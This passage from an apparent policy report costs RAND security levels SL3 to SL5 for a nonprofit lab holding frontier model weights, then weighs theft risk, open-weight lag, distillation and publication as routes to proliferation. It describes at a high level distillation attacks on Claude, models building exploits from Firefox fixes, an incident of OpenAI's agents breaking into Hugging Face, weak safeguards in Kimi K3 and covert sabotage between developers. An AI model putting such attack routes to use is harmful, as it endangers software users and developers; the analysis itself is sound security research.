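**Staff.** The Pentagon's rate for an experienced IT specialist comes to about $203,000 a year with benefits. If benefits and overheads add 25 percent to pay, that covers a salary of about $162,000. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Information Security Analysts* gives a median salary of $129,180 for May 2025, and the best-paid tenth earned more than $199,850. The Pentagon's rate would therefore hire a fairly good analyst, but not one a frontier company is trying to recruit. Anthropic's job advert for a *Staff+ Software Security Engineer* offers $405,000 to $485,000 for someone with at least eight years of experience. Its advert for a senior security engineer, in a copy posted by Index Ventures, offers $320,000 to $405,000. The midpoint of the combined range is about $400,000, or $500,000 with the same 25 percent added. These figures exclude shares, which a nonprofit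 can't offer.

RAND's benchmarks are a team of two dozen people at SL3 and about 100 at SL4. For SL5, the calculation uses an assumed team of 100 to 150, plus guards, vetting staff and hardware inspectors. The high value also includes a round-the-clock guard for each of ten key people.

**Outside testing.** Elite red teams rarely publish their fees, but ten testers working for three months at the Pentagon's outside rate would cost about $1.4 million, a little more than the budget of the OC3 operation they'd be imitating. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) estimates, "with very high uncertainty", that a basic outside audit of an AI company costs $300,000 to $600,000, a deeper one $1 million or more, and continuous technical checking several million dollars a year. At SL3, the lab would pay for one or two red-team exercises a year and an audit. At SL4, the high value includes $10 million for testers,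 the full budget of an OC4 operation. At SL5, it covers four exercises of that size.

**Computing.** RAND doesn't ask for confidential computing below SL4, so the low value for SL3 is zero. The other values come from slowdowns measured on a single machine with B200 processors, on the assumption that a whole cluster would slow down by the same proportion.

**Research time.** The calculation assumes that 120 of the lab's 200 staff are researchers who each cost $500,000 a year, for a total of $60 million. Nobody, including Anthropic, appears to have published how much time strict security takes from researchers. Suppose each researcher spends a fifth of the week working directly with the weights, and a colleague spends an hour reviewing each hour of that work. The reviews would then use a fifth of the research payroll. The assumed range for SL4, 10 to 30 percent, is centred on that figure.

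**Building and equipment.** The Pentagon's set-up estimate for CMMC Level 3, $21.1 million, excludes the 110 basic requirements. The low value adds $10 million for these. The high value adds $49 million, which is half of what they would cost if each were as expensive as one of Level 3's extra measures. SL4 adds the cost of securing or replacing the lab's machine-learning software, plus $3 million for FedRAMP authorisation, based on what one small cloud provider spent. SL5 adds rooms and a shielded hall, and doubles the equipment cost because RAND's layers of defence increase from four to eight.

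The calculation leaves out the Pentagon's yearly maintenance estimate because adding it to B ÷ L would probably count much of the replacement work twice.

| Input | Low | High | Sourced or assumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMMC Level 3 measures | $21.1 million | $21.1 million | Sourced |
| The 110 basic requirements | $10 million | $49 million | Assumed |
| Changes of the FedRAMP kind, from SL4 | $3 million | $3 million | Sourced |
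| Rewriting research software, from SL4 | 100 person-years | 200 person-years | Assumed |
| Equipment at SL5 | Twice SL4 | Twice SL4 | Assumed |
| Secure rooms for 60 people, SL5 | $4.5 million | $14 million | Low price sourced; area and high price partly assumed |
| Processor hall, SL5 | 30,000 square feet at $1,000 | 60,000 square feet at $1,560 | Low price sourced; area and high price partly assumed |
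| Useful life of equipment and software | 5 years | 3 years | Assumed |
| Useful life of rooms and hall | 20 years | 10 years | Assumed |
| One security specialist, per year | $203,000 | $500,000 | Pay sourced, overheads in the high value assumed |
| Security team at SL3 | 24 | 24 | Sourced |
| Security team at SL4 | 100 | 100 | Sourced |
| Security team at SL5 | 100 | 150 | Assumed |
| Guards, vetting and inspections, SL5 | $3.9 million | $9.2 million | Mostly assumed; some labour rates sourced |
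| Outside testing at SL3 | $1.7 million | $3.7 million | Audit prices and hourly rate sourced, amount of testing assumed |
| Outside testing at SL4 | $3.7 million | $13 million | As for SL3, with the OC4 budget sourced |
| Outside testing at SL5 | $13 million | $43 million | Assumed |
| Computing lost at SL3 | 0% | 3% | Measured on one machine, assumed for a cluster |
| Computing lost at SL4 | 3% | 13% | Measured on one machine, assumed for a cluster |
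| Computing lost at SL5 | 11% | 24% | Measured on one machine, assumed for a cluster |
| Research payroll | $60 million | $60 million | Assumed |
| Research time lost at SL3 | 5% | 15% | Assumed |
| Research time lost at SL4 | 10% | 30% | Assumed |
| Research time lost at SL5 | 20% | 50% | Assumed |

### What the example lab would pay

The table gives the result in millions of dollars a year.

| Term | SL3 | SL4 | SL5 |
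|---|---|---|---|
| Building and equipment, B ÷ L | 6–23 | 11–58 | 23–126 |
| Security staff, S | 5–12 | 20–50 | 24–84 |
| Outside testing, T | 2–4 | 4–13 | 13–43 |
| Computing lost, C | 0–15 | 15–65 | 55–120 |
| Research time lost, R | 3–9 | 6–18 | 12–30 |
| **Total** | **16–63** | **56–204** | **127–403** |
| Part that needs new money (first three rows) | 13–39 | 35–121 | 60–253 |
| Total as a share of the computing budget | 3–13% | 11–41% | 25–81% |

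SL3 looks affordable for an organisation that spends $500 million a year on computing, since even the high estimate is less than seven weeks of that budget. The larger increase is from SL3 to SL4, where both the low and high totals more than triple. Most of that increase comes from the team of 100, the rewritten software and the slower processors.

Spending the amount in the SL5 column wouldn't guarantee that the lab reached SL5. The figure assumes that suitable processors are on sale and that private vetting is good enough, neither of which is true yet, and it excludes the cost of the research that both would need. Nevo's far higher estimate for government-built facilities appears to cover whole data centres.

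The first year would also cost much more than the average year. At SL4, the lab would have to pay $54 million to $173 million for equipment and software before it had weights worth stealing. A lab that depends on yearly grants might therefore fail to reach SL4 even if its donors could easily afford the average yearly cost.

### Whether lost research time is the biggest cost

People who work on frontier security often say that slower research is the largest cost. We can test this with the formula by setting every term to its low value, then raising one term at a time to its high value. The table shows how much each change increases the total, in millions of dollars a year.

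| Term raised from low to high | SL3 | SL4 | SL5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building and equipment | 17 | 47 | 103 |
| Security staff | 7 | 30 | 60 |
| Outside testing | 2 | 9 | 30 |
| Computing lost | 15 | 50 | 65 |
| Research time lost, salaries only | 6 | 12 | 18 |
| Research time lost, with the computing it directs | 56 | 112 | 168 |

If an hour of lost research costs only the researcher's salary, research time is one of the less important inputs, because the lab spends more than eight times as much on computing as on researchers. Equipment matters most at SL3 and SL5, while slower processors matter slightly more than equipment at SL4.

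But a researcher who waits a day for approval may also leave processors without useful work. If the whole cluster depended on the researchers' pace, a 20 percent slowdown would waste 20 percent of the $560 million that the lab spends on researchers and computing together. The totals would then rise to between $41 million and $138 million at SL3, $106 million and $354 million at SL4, and $227 million and $653 million at SL5. These totals are slightly too high because they count some lost computing twice, but research time becomes the largest input at every level.

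The truth is somewhere between the two. If x is the share of the computing that goes to waste when researchers slow down, raising research time from low to high at SL4 adds this much, in millions of dollars:

(60 + 500x) × (0.30 − 0.10) = 12 + 100x

This exceeds the $50 million of computing lost to protection once x is more than 0.38. So research time is the most important input at SL4 if at least two-fifths of the computing depends on how fast people can work. The threshold is a little over a fifth at SL3 and almost three-fifths at SL5.

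A lab that spends most of its computing on one long training run is probably below these thresholds, since the run continues while people wait, while a lab that runs thousands of small experiments, each depending on the last, is probably above them. The example lab would do both. It can lower x at almost no cost by queuing approved jobs to run whenever researchers are waiting for a signature.

The most useful measurement the lab could make is therefore a small trial. It could ask ten researchers to work for a month under the proposed SL4 rules, on a model that needs no protection, and compare their progress with ten colleagues' progress. Their salaries for the month would total about $830,000, and most of that money would still pay for useful research.

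### The same budget with ten times the computing

Suppose a larger lab spends $5 billion a year on computing and has 1,000 staff, including 600 researchers. Some costs grow with the number of processors, including those of lost computing, the hall and weekly inspections. Others grow with the number of people, including those of lost research time and vetting. Red-team exercises, approved research tools and a team that can find unknown software flaws cost about the same for either lab, so the calculation keeps them fixed. At SL3, RAND's rule of 5 percent of headcount raises the security team from 24 to 50.

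| Level | Example lab, $500 million of computing | Share | Larger lab, $5 billion of computing | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL3 | $16–63 million | 3–13% | $33–247 million | 0.7–5% |
| SL4 | $56–204 million | 11–41% | $215–861 million | 4–17% |
| SL5 | $127–403 million | 25–81% | $0.7–1.7 billion | 14–34% |

At SL4, equipment, staff and testing cost $35 million to $121 million a year at both labs. That is 7 to 24 percent of the smaller computing budget and 0.7 to 2.4 percent of the larger one. Lost computing adds 3 to 13 percent of the budget at either lab. For a lab with a $50 million computing budget, the fixed costs alone would be at least 70 percent of that budget.

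This probably understates the larger lab's costs, because it would need more than 100 security specialists if it worked at several sites or had customers. But even if its fixed costs tripled, they would still be a much smaller share of its budget than the example lab's fixed costs are of its budget. This gives a nonprofit a strong reason to share the fixed costs with somebody else.

### Ways to pay less

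None of the arrangements below has a published price, so the estimates use the same formula and inputs. For shared facilities, they assume five tenants split the equipment, security staff and testing equally. Each tenant also keeps its own team of two dozen, because it still has to control what its own people do.

| Arrangement | Security level | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| The example lab on its own | SL4 | $56–204 million |
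| A secured section of a large cloud | SL4 | $33–119 million |
| The example lab on its own | SL5 | $127–403 million |
| A facility shared by five tenants | SL5 | $84–213 million |
| A government-hosted facility, free to its users | SL5 | $72–162 million |
| A small enclave for 20 researchers | SL4 | $32–101 million |
| A small enclave for 20 researchers | SL5 | $56–207 million |
| 20 researchers working inside a company | The company's own | $2–6 million |
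| No closed weights | Ordinary good practice | $0.6–2.5 million |

**A secured section of a large cloud** would save the lab roughly 40 percent at SL4, before the provider adds its profit. The lab would still lose the same computing and research time, which limits the saving. It would also have to trust the provider's technicians, who have physical access to the machines. The lab should ask for its own locked rooms, a list of everyone who can enter them, and the right to send its own inspectors. A provider might refuse all three requests from a customer this small.

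**A government-hosted or shared facility** would help most at SL5, where the fixed costs are highest. If the government charged nothing for security, the main remaining drawbacks for the lab would be slower processors and slower research. No such facility exists yet, and Nevo's proposed pilots wouldn't train models. The lab would also need the government's permission to do its work, which could be a problem if it wanted to publish findings that embarrassed an agency or a favoured company.

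**A small enclave** suits a lab where few people need direct access to the weights. Suppose 20 researchers work in the enclave with a tenth of the lab's computing, and everybody else uses open-weight models. The lab would still need the full security team and testing programme, but perhaps half the equipment. An SL5 enclave would then cost about as much as SL4 for the whole lab.

Having fewer people also lowers the chance that one of them is a spy. *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025) assumes that about 0.5 percent of the leading American AI company's employees are secretly working for another state, roughly the rate among the most important staff of the Manhattan Project. At that rate, the example lab would have about a 63 percent chance of at least one spy among 200 people, but only about 10 percent among 20. The 0.5 percent figure comes from a scenario about a race between the United States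 and China, so it may be too high for a nonprofit that few states have noticed.

But a small enclave can't hold the training run for a frontier-capable model. A lab that trains its own model also has to protect the large training cluster, which removes most of the saving. The enclave is practical for a lab that borrows a company's finished weights or gives an open model a dangerous new ability.

**Working inside a company** is by far the cheapest way to study closed weights. The estimate covers screening 20 researchers, paying two company employees to supervise them, and losing 10 to 50 percent of the researchers' time. The company already pays for the guards, secure software and processors. In return, it can decide which experiments the researchers run and may ask to review their papers. The nonprofit should settle both points in a contract before the work starts, because researchers whose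 access depends on the company's goodwill have a reason to avoid unwelcome findings.

**Holding no closed weights** removes nearly all of the cost. The nonprofit would still spend a few hundred thousand to a few million dollars on three to five specialists to protect passwords, laptops and private data. Resolution, an alignment lab formerly called Sequent, is close to this model. In 2026, it announced a $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving. Of that, $108 million is the base amount, and $52 million depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing the lab needs.

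Resolution plans to spend part of the grant on access to AI models that help with mathematical reasoning and on processors for small and medium-sized experiments. It ruled out large training runs, which spares it most of the costs in this budget, though it didn't give security as the reason. If it wanted to hold a frontier-capable model at SL4, the fixed costs alone would use up its $108 million base in about three years at the low value and in less than one at the high value.

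Resolution's plan works because its research on alignment theory doesn't depend on owning the best model. The restriction would be much more serious for a nonprofit that mainly studied how the most capable models behave internally. That nonprofit could still start with open models and then ask a company to let a few people repeat the important experiments on a closed one.

### Whether philanthropy could pay

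There is enough philanthropic money for SL4, at least on paper. All seven of Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their wealth (Fore, 2026, *Anthropic’s billionaire cofounders are giving away 80% of their wealth*). Other employees have pledged shares that could be worth billions, and the company says it will match them. In March 2026, Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* estimated that the founders' pledges would be worth $37.8 billion if Anthropic went public at its then-current valuation of $380 billion.

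An endowment that paid out 5 percent a year would need $1.1 billion to $4.1 billion to cover the example lab's SL4 costs indefinitely. That is 3 to 11 percent of the founders' pledges. Funding the lab's computing the same way would take another $10 billion, so a donor who could afford to run the lab could probably also pay to secure it.

Pledged money may not all arrive, though. Transformer points out that the Giving What We Can pledge, which several people at Anthropic have signed, isn't legally binding, and that a fall in Anthropic's value would reduce what its staff give. Much of the money may also go to global health or politics. A lab that relied on these donors would have a conflict of interest if it published judgements about Anthropic's models. METR refuses money from AI companies and their executives for this reason, and a lab that wanted the same independence would have far fewer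 potential donors.

The largest estimate comes from Nan Ransohoff's essay *The Third Wave of American Philanthropy*, as reported in the Center for Global Development's *Putting the AI Windfall to Work* (2026). She suggests that wealth from AI may add $37 billion to $100 billion a year to charitable spending. Even the high SL4 total would be less than 1 percent of $37 billion.

Her estimate depends heavily on how fast rich people give. A contributor to Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* objects that she assumes a rate of around 10 percent a year, whereas in two earlier waves of new wealth even the rich gave away only about 1 to 1.5 percent a year. At those rates, her range would fall to between $4 billion and $15 billion. The same contributor thinks her estimate could also be far too low. But every cause that philanthropists care about would share the money, and if the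 total were $4 billion, the lab would need up to 5 percent of it for SL4 security alone. The size of the grants that AI safety funders actually make is probably a better guide to what one lab can raise. By that measure, SL3 is within reach and SL4 would be a very large request.

### What money can't buy quickly

A rich donor can commit money much faster than a lab can become secure. Resolution's grant took six weeks from the first conversation to confirmation, whereas RAND allows six to 12 months to put SL3 in place. Above SL3, several things a lab needs aren't for sale or involve a wait that extra money hardly shortens.

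**Experienced and cleared people.** About 192,900 people worked as information security analysts in the United States in 2025, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics expects the number of jobs to grow by 21 percent over ten years. But few analysts have defended a system against a state, and at SL4 the example lab would need at least ten who have.

Security clearances are a separate problem because only the government can grant them. Nevo wants the government to speed up clearances for key people in the industry, and says better screening of AI staff may require changes to employment law. He cites the rules for nuclear plants as a precedent. Congress or a regulator would have to make those changes, and a nonprofit can do little beyond asking for them.

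**Intelligence about threats.** An intelligence agency may know that a foreign service is recruiting at a particular lab or has found a flaw in a particular router. Commercial suppliers sell reports on known hacking groups, but they don't have access to what an agency learns from its own spies and intercepts. Nevo proposes a programme to collect intelligence about threats to AI and share it with companies and other important organisations. Until that programme exists, the nonprofit would have to plan for the most capable attackers without knowing whether any of them were interested in it.

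The same limit applies to testing. Nevo says commercial testers can't copy the methods that intelligence and military agencies would use, so even the $43 million the budget allows for SL5 testing would buy tests weaker than the attack the lab fears.

**Secure hardware.** *AI Security Priorities* notes that today's confidential computing wasn't built to withstand sustained attacks by highly capable adversaries. Stronger chips are years away, and Thiergart and colleagues warn that customers can't gain influence over a design after its early stages. If a donor offered the lab an extra $100 million for better chips next year, the lab would probably find none to buy. Labs that placed a joint order might persuade a manufacturer to change a later design.

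**Time.** The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that securing hardware supply chains and facilities would probably take years. Dean's forecast was more optimistic. It assumed that going from SL3 to SL5 would take about 12 months, but only if the government treated the work as a top priority. It also assumed that very capable AI systems would help. Dean also reports anonymous polls from security workshops in April 2025, in which most respondents thought SL5 would need government help and take more than six months.

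A lab that plans to train a frontier-capable model in two years should therefore start now to recruit the ten people with experience of state attackers. If it waits until the model is nearly finished, it may only have time to reach SL3, even if it has the money for SL4.

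## Whether another holder of weights would add to proliferation

Even a lab with enough money and time to reach SL4 would be one more place from which someone could steal a frontier-capable model. Such a theft would add to proliferation if it gave a dangerous capability to people or states that did not have it. A sixth target may change little if a thief can already choose among five companies, or can wait a few months and download a model that is as good, but it may change a lot if it is much easier to steal from than the others.

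### One more target

A thief who wants a frontier model and doesn't care whose it is needs only one holder to fail. Suppose five companies each have a 10 percent chance of losing their weights in a given year. That figure is invented, since nobody has measured the real one. If the thefts are independent, the chance that all five companies keep their weights is 0.9⁵, or 59 percent, which leaves a 41 percent chance that at least one loses them. A sixth holder with a yearly chance *p* of theft changes the result to:

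chance of at least one theft = 1 − 0.9⁵ × (1 − *p*)

The last column of the table repeats the calculation for five companies with much better security.

| Sixth holder's yearly chance of theft | At least one theft, if the other five have a 10% chance each | At least one theft, if the other five have a 2% chance each |
|---|---|---|
| No sixth holder | 41% | 10% |
| 2% | 42% | 11% |
| 10% | 47% | 19% |
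| 30% | 59% | 37% |

When the companies are fairly easy to steal from, a well-guarded lab adds about one percentage point to the total risk of theft, and a badly guarded one adds 18. When the companies are hard to steal from, the badly guarded lab almost quadruples the total risk. The argument that somebody else will leak the weights anyway therefore gets weaker as the companies' security improves.

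If a nonprofit holds a copy of a company's model, the company will care more about that model than about the whole field. If the company and the nonprofit each have a 10 percent chance of losing their copy, the chance that at least one copy gets out is 19 percent. With the company's risk still at 10 percent, the total is 12 percent if the nonprofit's risk is 2 percent, and 37 percent if it is 30 percent.

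All these figures assume that thefts are independent, meaning that a theft from one holder makes a theft from another neither more nor less likely. That assumption fails if holders share weaknesses. They may use the same processors, cloud provider or contractor, and one flaw could expose all of them at once. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance each year that a shared flaw leads to theft from every holder, and that each holder's total yearly risk, including the shared flaw, is 10 percent. The chance of at least one theft in a year is then 27.5 percent with five holders and 31.3 percent with six. The sixth holder adds about 4 percentage points instead of 6 because part of its risk comes from the shared flaw, which would lead to theft from the other five anyway.

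Attackers also choose their targets. If a thief could make only one serious attempt a year and knew which holder was weakest, adding a sixth lab with a 2 or 10 percent chance of theft would change nothing. Adding one with a 30 percent chance would raise the thief's chance of success from 10 to 30 percent. On that model, the new lab adds no risk if it is no easier to rob than the weakest company. The strongest states, though, could try all six.

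A theft from one holder can also make it easier to steal from another. A nonprofit with a company's model would have documents about the model's architecture, and perhaps accounts on the company's systems. A thief could use either to attack the company.

### How long a capability stays private

A stolen model loses much of its value once anyone can download a similar one, but the calculations so far treat every theft as equally harmful. People who think another holder adds little to proliferation usually rely on this loss of value. They measure the harm from a theft by how much sooner it makes a capability available.

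Several groups have measured how far open-weight models trail closed ones. In *Open-weight models*, Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, puts the average lag at around three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. Even a short lag can mean a large difference in ability. Epoch AI equates the average gap to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart.

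*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures each major open-weight model's lag from the first day a publicly available closed model matched its score to the day its weights came out. When Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, the model was 64 days behind. By 3 December no better open model had appeared, so the lag had grown to 93 days. On that date, the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

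Hacking ability has followed a different course. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, covers two kinds of test. On 70 short tasks, the Chinese model GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. On a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 matched a model released almost seven months earlier. AISI treats the second result as weaker evidence because it has fewer tests of that kind and its simulated networks have no active defenders.

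In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry reports that the next model in the series, GLM-5.3, was six to seven months behind on Epoch AI's hacking index in October. AISI and Epoch AI use different tests, so the two results don't show whether the gap widened.

| What the test measured | Open-weight model | Lag | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| General ability, October 2025 | Best available, on average | About 3 months | Epoch AI |
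| General ability, January to May 2026 | Best available, on average | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| General ability, 3 December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days | Raschka |
| General ability, 3 December 2026 | Amazon Ergo | 177 days | Raschka |
| Hacking, models released January to September 2025 | Leading models | 6–10 months | AISI |
| Hacking, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4–7 months | AISI |
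| Hacking, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months | Barry |

The lag may be growing. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, from late November, suggests that it could reach nine months because of tighter American rules on renting processors to Chinese firms and better defences against copying. This forecast is based on press reports, and Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag in early December was much shorter than nine months.

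These measurements probably understate how long a secret model stays ahead. They start from the day a closed model became public, but as Raschka notes, a company may have reached the same score earlier in private. A thief could steal the model before its release. Developers can also tune models to do well on public tests, which would make an open model look closer to the frontier than it is.

#### What a theft would bring forward

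A rough formula combines the lag with the chance of theft. Suppose the example lab's model is level with the best closed models, and an equally good open one will appear *L* months later. If the lab has a yearly chance *p* of theft, spread evenly over the year, the chance that a thief takes the model before the open one appears is about *p* × *L* ÷ 12. Such a thief would have it *L* ÷ 2 months early on average. Multiplying the two gives:

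average months brought forward = *p* × *L*² ÷ 24

| Lab's yearly chance of theft | Lag of 4 months | Lag of 7 months | Lag of 9 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | Under half a day | 1 day | 2 days |
| 10% | 2 days | 6 days | 10 days |
| 30% | 6 days | 19 days | 31 days |

The average of two days understates the effect of a successful theft, because it combines a 97 percent chance of no head start with a 3 percent chance of a head start of about two months. The length of the lag matters more, because the average grows with the square of the lag. A longer lag gives the thief more time to succeed and a longer head start after succeeding, so going from four months to nine makes the average five times larger. If the lab's model were two months behind the best closed ones, with an open equivalent only two months away, the average at a 10 percent chance of theft would fall to half a day.

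The formula leaves out other thefts. A thief who had already stolen a similar model from a company would not get such a model any sooner by stealing the lab's.

### Copying a model without stealing it

Distillation, or training on another model's answers, partly explains why the lag may be so short, and anyone with an account can attempt it.

Anthropic has published the most detailed accusations. Its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of holding more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. By September it had named at least seven Chinese developers. Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) reports that Anthropic attributed over 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba alone, with a peak of almost three million a day.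 Every request included an instruction that made Claude write out its reasoning before answering, and Alibaba allegedly used that reasoning to train its Qwen models.

These are one company's claims about its competitors, and Tom's Hardware reports that several leading Chinese labs deny that distillation explains their progress. Even if Anthropic's counts are right, they don't show how much the copying helped. A developer still needs processors, a strong model to start from and engineers who know how to use the data.

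Anthropic has since made copying harder. According to its *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), early evidence suggests that new methods cut the data that distillers collect by around 90 to 99 percent. CNN Chile's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de copiar su inteligencia artificial* reports that the company expects attackers and defenders to keep adapting to each other indefinitely, and that it hasn't yet faced a very sophisticated, persistent attempt to get round the new defences. Zhipu, the developer of the GLM models, reportedly turned to an older Claude model and to another company's model when those defences made attacks on one Claude model less useful.

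The example lab would add almost nothing to this problem, because it has no customer accounts to abuse. If each of the exchanges attributed to Alibaba produced 1,000 tokens, they would total 151 billion tokens. The lab's 200 staff would need more than two years to generate that much with their model, so nobody could hide copying on that scale in their ordinary use.

Better defences against distillation could make theft more tempting, however. A developer that can no longer train on a rival model's answers may fall further behind, and stolen weights would then save it more time. If that happens, the lab should expect more serious attacks even though the lab itself has not changed.

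### When a few months matter

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it gave access only to selected defenders because the model could build complete hacking tools on its own. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that those defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. About five months after the announcement, Fasano and colleagues judged that GLM-5.3 had given everyone comparable abilities. If somebody had stolen Mythos Preview in its first weeks, attackers would have had it for about four months while only defenders were meant to have it, which is long enough to do a lot of damage.

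Fasano and colleagues work for or with Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in describing a free competitor as dangerous. But independent testers also rate the recent open models as good at hacking. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the strongest open-weight model for hacking when it came out, though still well below the best closed American models. The Decoder reports that Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 in a joint British and American test but was also far behind the leading American models, and that its safeguards did not block attacks or the development of hacking tools.

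Finding a flaw doesn't protect people until a fix reaches them. In an October test, Epoch AI researchers used GLM-5.3 to turn Firefox security fixes into working attacks before the fixes had reached users. They succeeded for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each, which is within the budget RAND assumes for an amateur. Defenders need time to find flaws, write fixes and deliver them, and an early theft of the weights takes away some of that time.

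The lag argument also depends on somebody eventually publishing an equivalent model. So far somebody always has, but AISI warns that its results don't predict whether open-weight models will repeat the large jump in hacking ability that closed models made in April 2026. A government might ban the release of models that could help with biological weapons, or developers might agree not to release them. The lag for that capability could then last years, and theft would become one of the few ways to get it. The four-month figure may therefore not apply to the models that most need security.

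Even if rivals catch up, they may want to damage a model instead of stealing it. Thiergart argues in *Security* that when AI models begin to do much of AI research, two evenly matched developers will have strong reasons to sabotage each other. Covert sabotage could waste a rival's resources for a long time before anyone noticed. She adds that other states with strong hacking abilities would still have their own reasons to attack after China had caught up.

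A nonprofit that stayed out of the AI race would be a less obvious target for sabotage. But if companies and governments relied on its judgement of whether a kind of model was safe, an attacker could tamper with its experiments so that a dangerous model passed. The nonprofit would need to protect its results from tampering for as long as people relied on them, even after its weights were out of date.

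### Published methods

A nonprofit may spread more capability by publishing its research than by having its model weights stolen. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call the techniques and design knowledge that improve AI systems "algorithmic insights". They cite an estimate that between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing needed to reach a fixed level of performance in language models about every eight months.

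That rate gives a way to compare a paper with a theft. Suppose the example lab publishes a training method that cuts the computing needed for a given result by a quarter. The method is then worth this much ordinary progress:

8 × log₂(1 ÷ 0.75) ≈ 3.3 months

This is close to how far open-weight models have recently lagged in general ability, and publication is certain, while a theft is only possible. The comparison is rough. Closed developers would also benefit, so the gap might not narrow, but dangerous capabilities could arrive earlier everywhere.

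Stolen weights are useful immediately. Somebody who learns a training method needs processors, data and skilled engineers to benefit from it, but can reuse it for every later model, so Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider some methods more valuable than any single model. A terrorist group would gain more from the weights, though it could sell a stolen method to somebody able to use it. A well-funded developer that was slightly behind might prefer the method.

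Methods applied after the main training are an exception, because many are cheap. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that better fine-tuning, prompting or software around a model could let small teams or individuals get more out of public models. So even a nonprofit that works only with open weights could add to proliferation. For instance, if it wrote better software to test how well Kimi K3 could hack and then published that software, an attacker could use it too.

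Safety research is hard to separate from capability research. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings of answers guide a model's training, makes models both better behaved and much more useful. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use it as their example of an insight that would have given anyone who got it early an advantage in every later model. They take no position on which insights a developer should share and call the question highly contested.

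The lab can reduce this risk more cheaply than it can secure the weights, either by publishing what it learned about a model's behaviour without the training recipe or by delaying a paper until public models already use similar methods. Either choice would make its work somewhat less credible, since other researchers couldn't fully check it. Anyone who stole the weights could also work out some of the methods the lab had withheld.

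### The effect on other developers

A new frontier lab might also make its rivals hurry. A company with a six-month lead can spend some of that time on testing, but one with a competitor only a month behind may feel that it can't. If the example lab became that competitor, it could lead labs everywhere to build dangerous models sooner, even if its own weights never leaked.

The direct effect is probably small, since the lab has far less money than the companies and takes no customers from them. The lab would compete more seriously for researchers. Each one it hired from a company would slow that company a little, though companies might respond by raising pay or hiring more people.

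The effect on proliferation would grow if the lab changed its plans. OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015 and added a profit-seeking arm in 2019, saying it would need to invest billions of dollars. A lab funded by gifts could face the same pressure once its next model cost more than its donors would pay, and the frontier model it already had would be an obvious product to sell. Donors who want to prevent this should set the lab's limits before the first training run, including what happens to the weights if the money runs out.

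A lab with no customers could also influence companies for the better by doing useful research under SL4 rules and publishing how the rules affected its productivity. Companies would then find it harder to claim that such rules are unworkable.

### The argument over who should hold dangerous weights

Almost no one seems to have argued in print for or against a philanthropic frontier lab. The closest arguments are about how many organisations should hold dangerous models and whether the public should have them too.

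In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, argue that states should keep the weights of the most dangerous AI systems away from terrorists and other rogue groups, much as they already restrict the materials for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. They don't set a maximum number of holders, but their reasoning supports having few, each with strong protection. By that reasoning, a nonprofit would have to show that its research justified adding another holder, and its good intentions would not make up for weak security. The argument is much stronger for capabilities that no open model has than for those that anyone can already download.

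Other people judge a release by its marginal risk, which is the harm it adds to what existing models and other tools already make possible. NTIA took that approach in 2024, when it advised the US government against restricting open weights for the time being. By this test, the example lab adds little risk if its model is no more dangerous than the best open one. But the baseline keeps rising, partly because of earlier releases, so a series of releases that each pass the test can add up to a large increase in danger.

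Supporters of openness also point out that defenders need good models. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke in. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos, who directs the nonprofit SaferAI, thinks that is overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. Both may be right about different victims, since a technology company can start using a new model within hours, while many hospitals would struggle to install an ordinary update that fast.

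The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes that companies be allowed to cooperate on security without breaking competition law if they agree to release capable open-weight models on a regular schedule, each after an independent risk evaluation. The example lab could use the same kind of evaluation to decide what to protect. If its model passed, the lab could publish the weights and save most of the cost of guarding them. If the model failed, the lab would have shown that the weights needed protection, and it would be hard to justify choosing a lower level of security to save money.

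The argument for another holder is that it could do independent safety research. AISI says that some safety research requires access to weights, including some of its own Model Transparency team's work. A nonprofit with its own model can run, repeat and publish experiments that a company might refuse to allow on its model.

But if open-weight models are only about four months behind, most researchers could wait and do the same experiment on a public model, without securing any weights or getting a company's permission. It is hard to argue that researchers can't wait a few months while also arguing that a lead of that length is too short to help a thief. Supporters of a nonprofit lab have two reasonable answers. Findings may be needed before a company deploys a model, when there is still time to change it. Also, two models with the same test scores may behave differently, so an experiment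 on Kimi can't settle whether Claude hides its intentions. Both answers favour access to a particular company's model, which a nonprofit wouldn't get by training its own.

### The four positions compared

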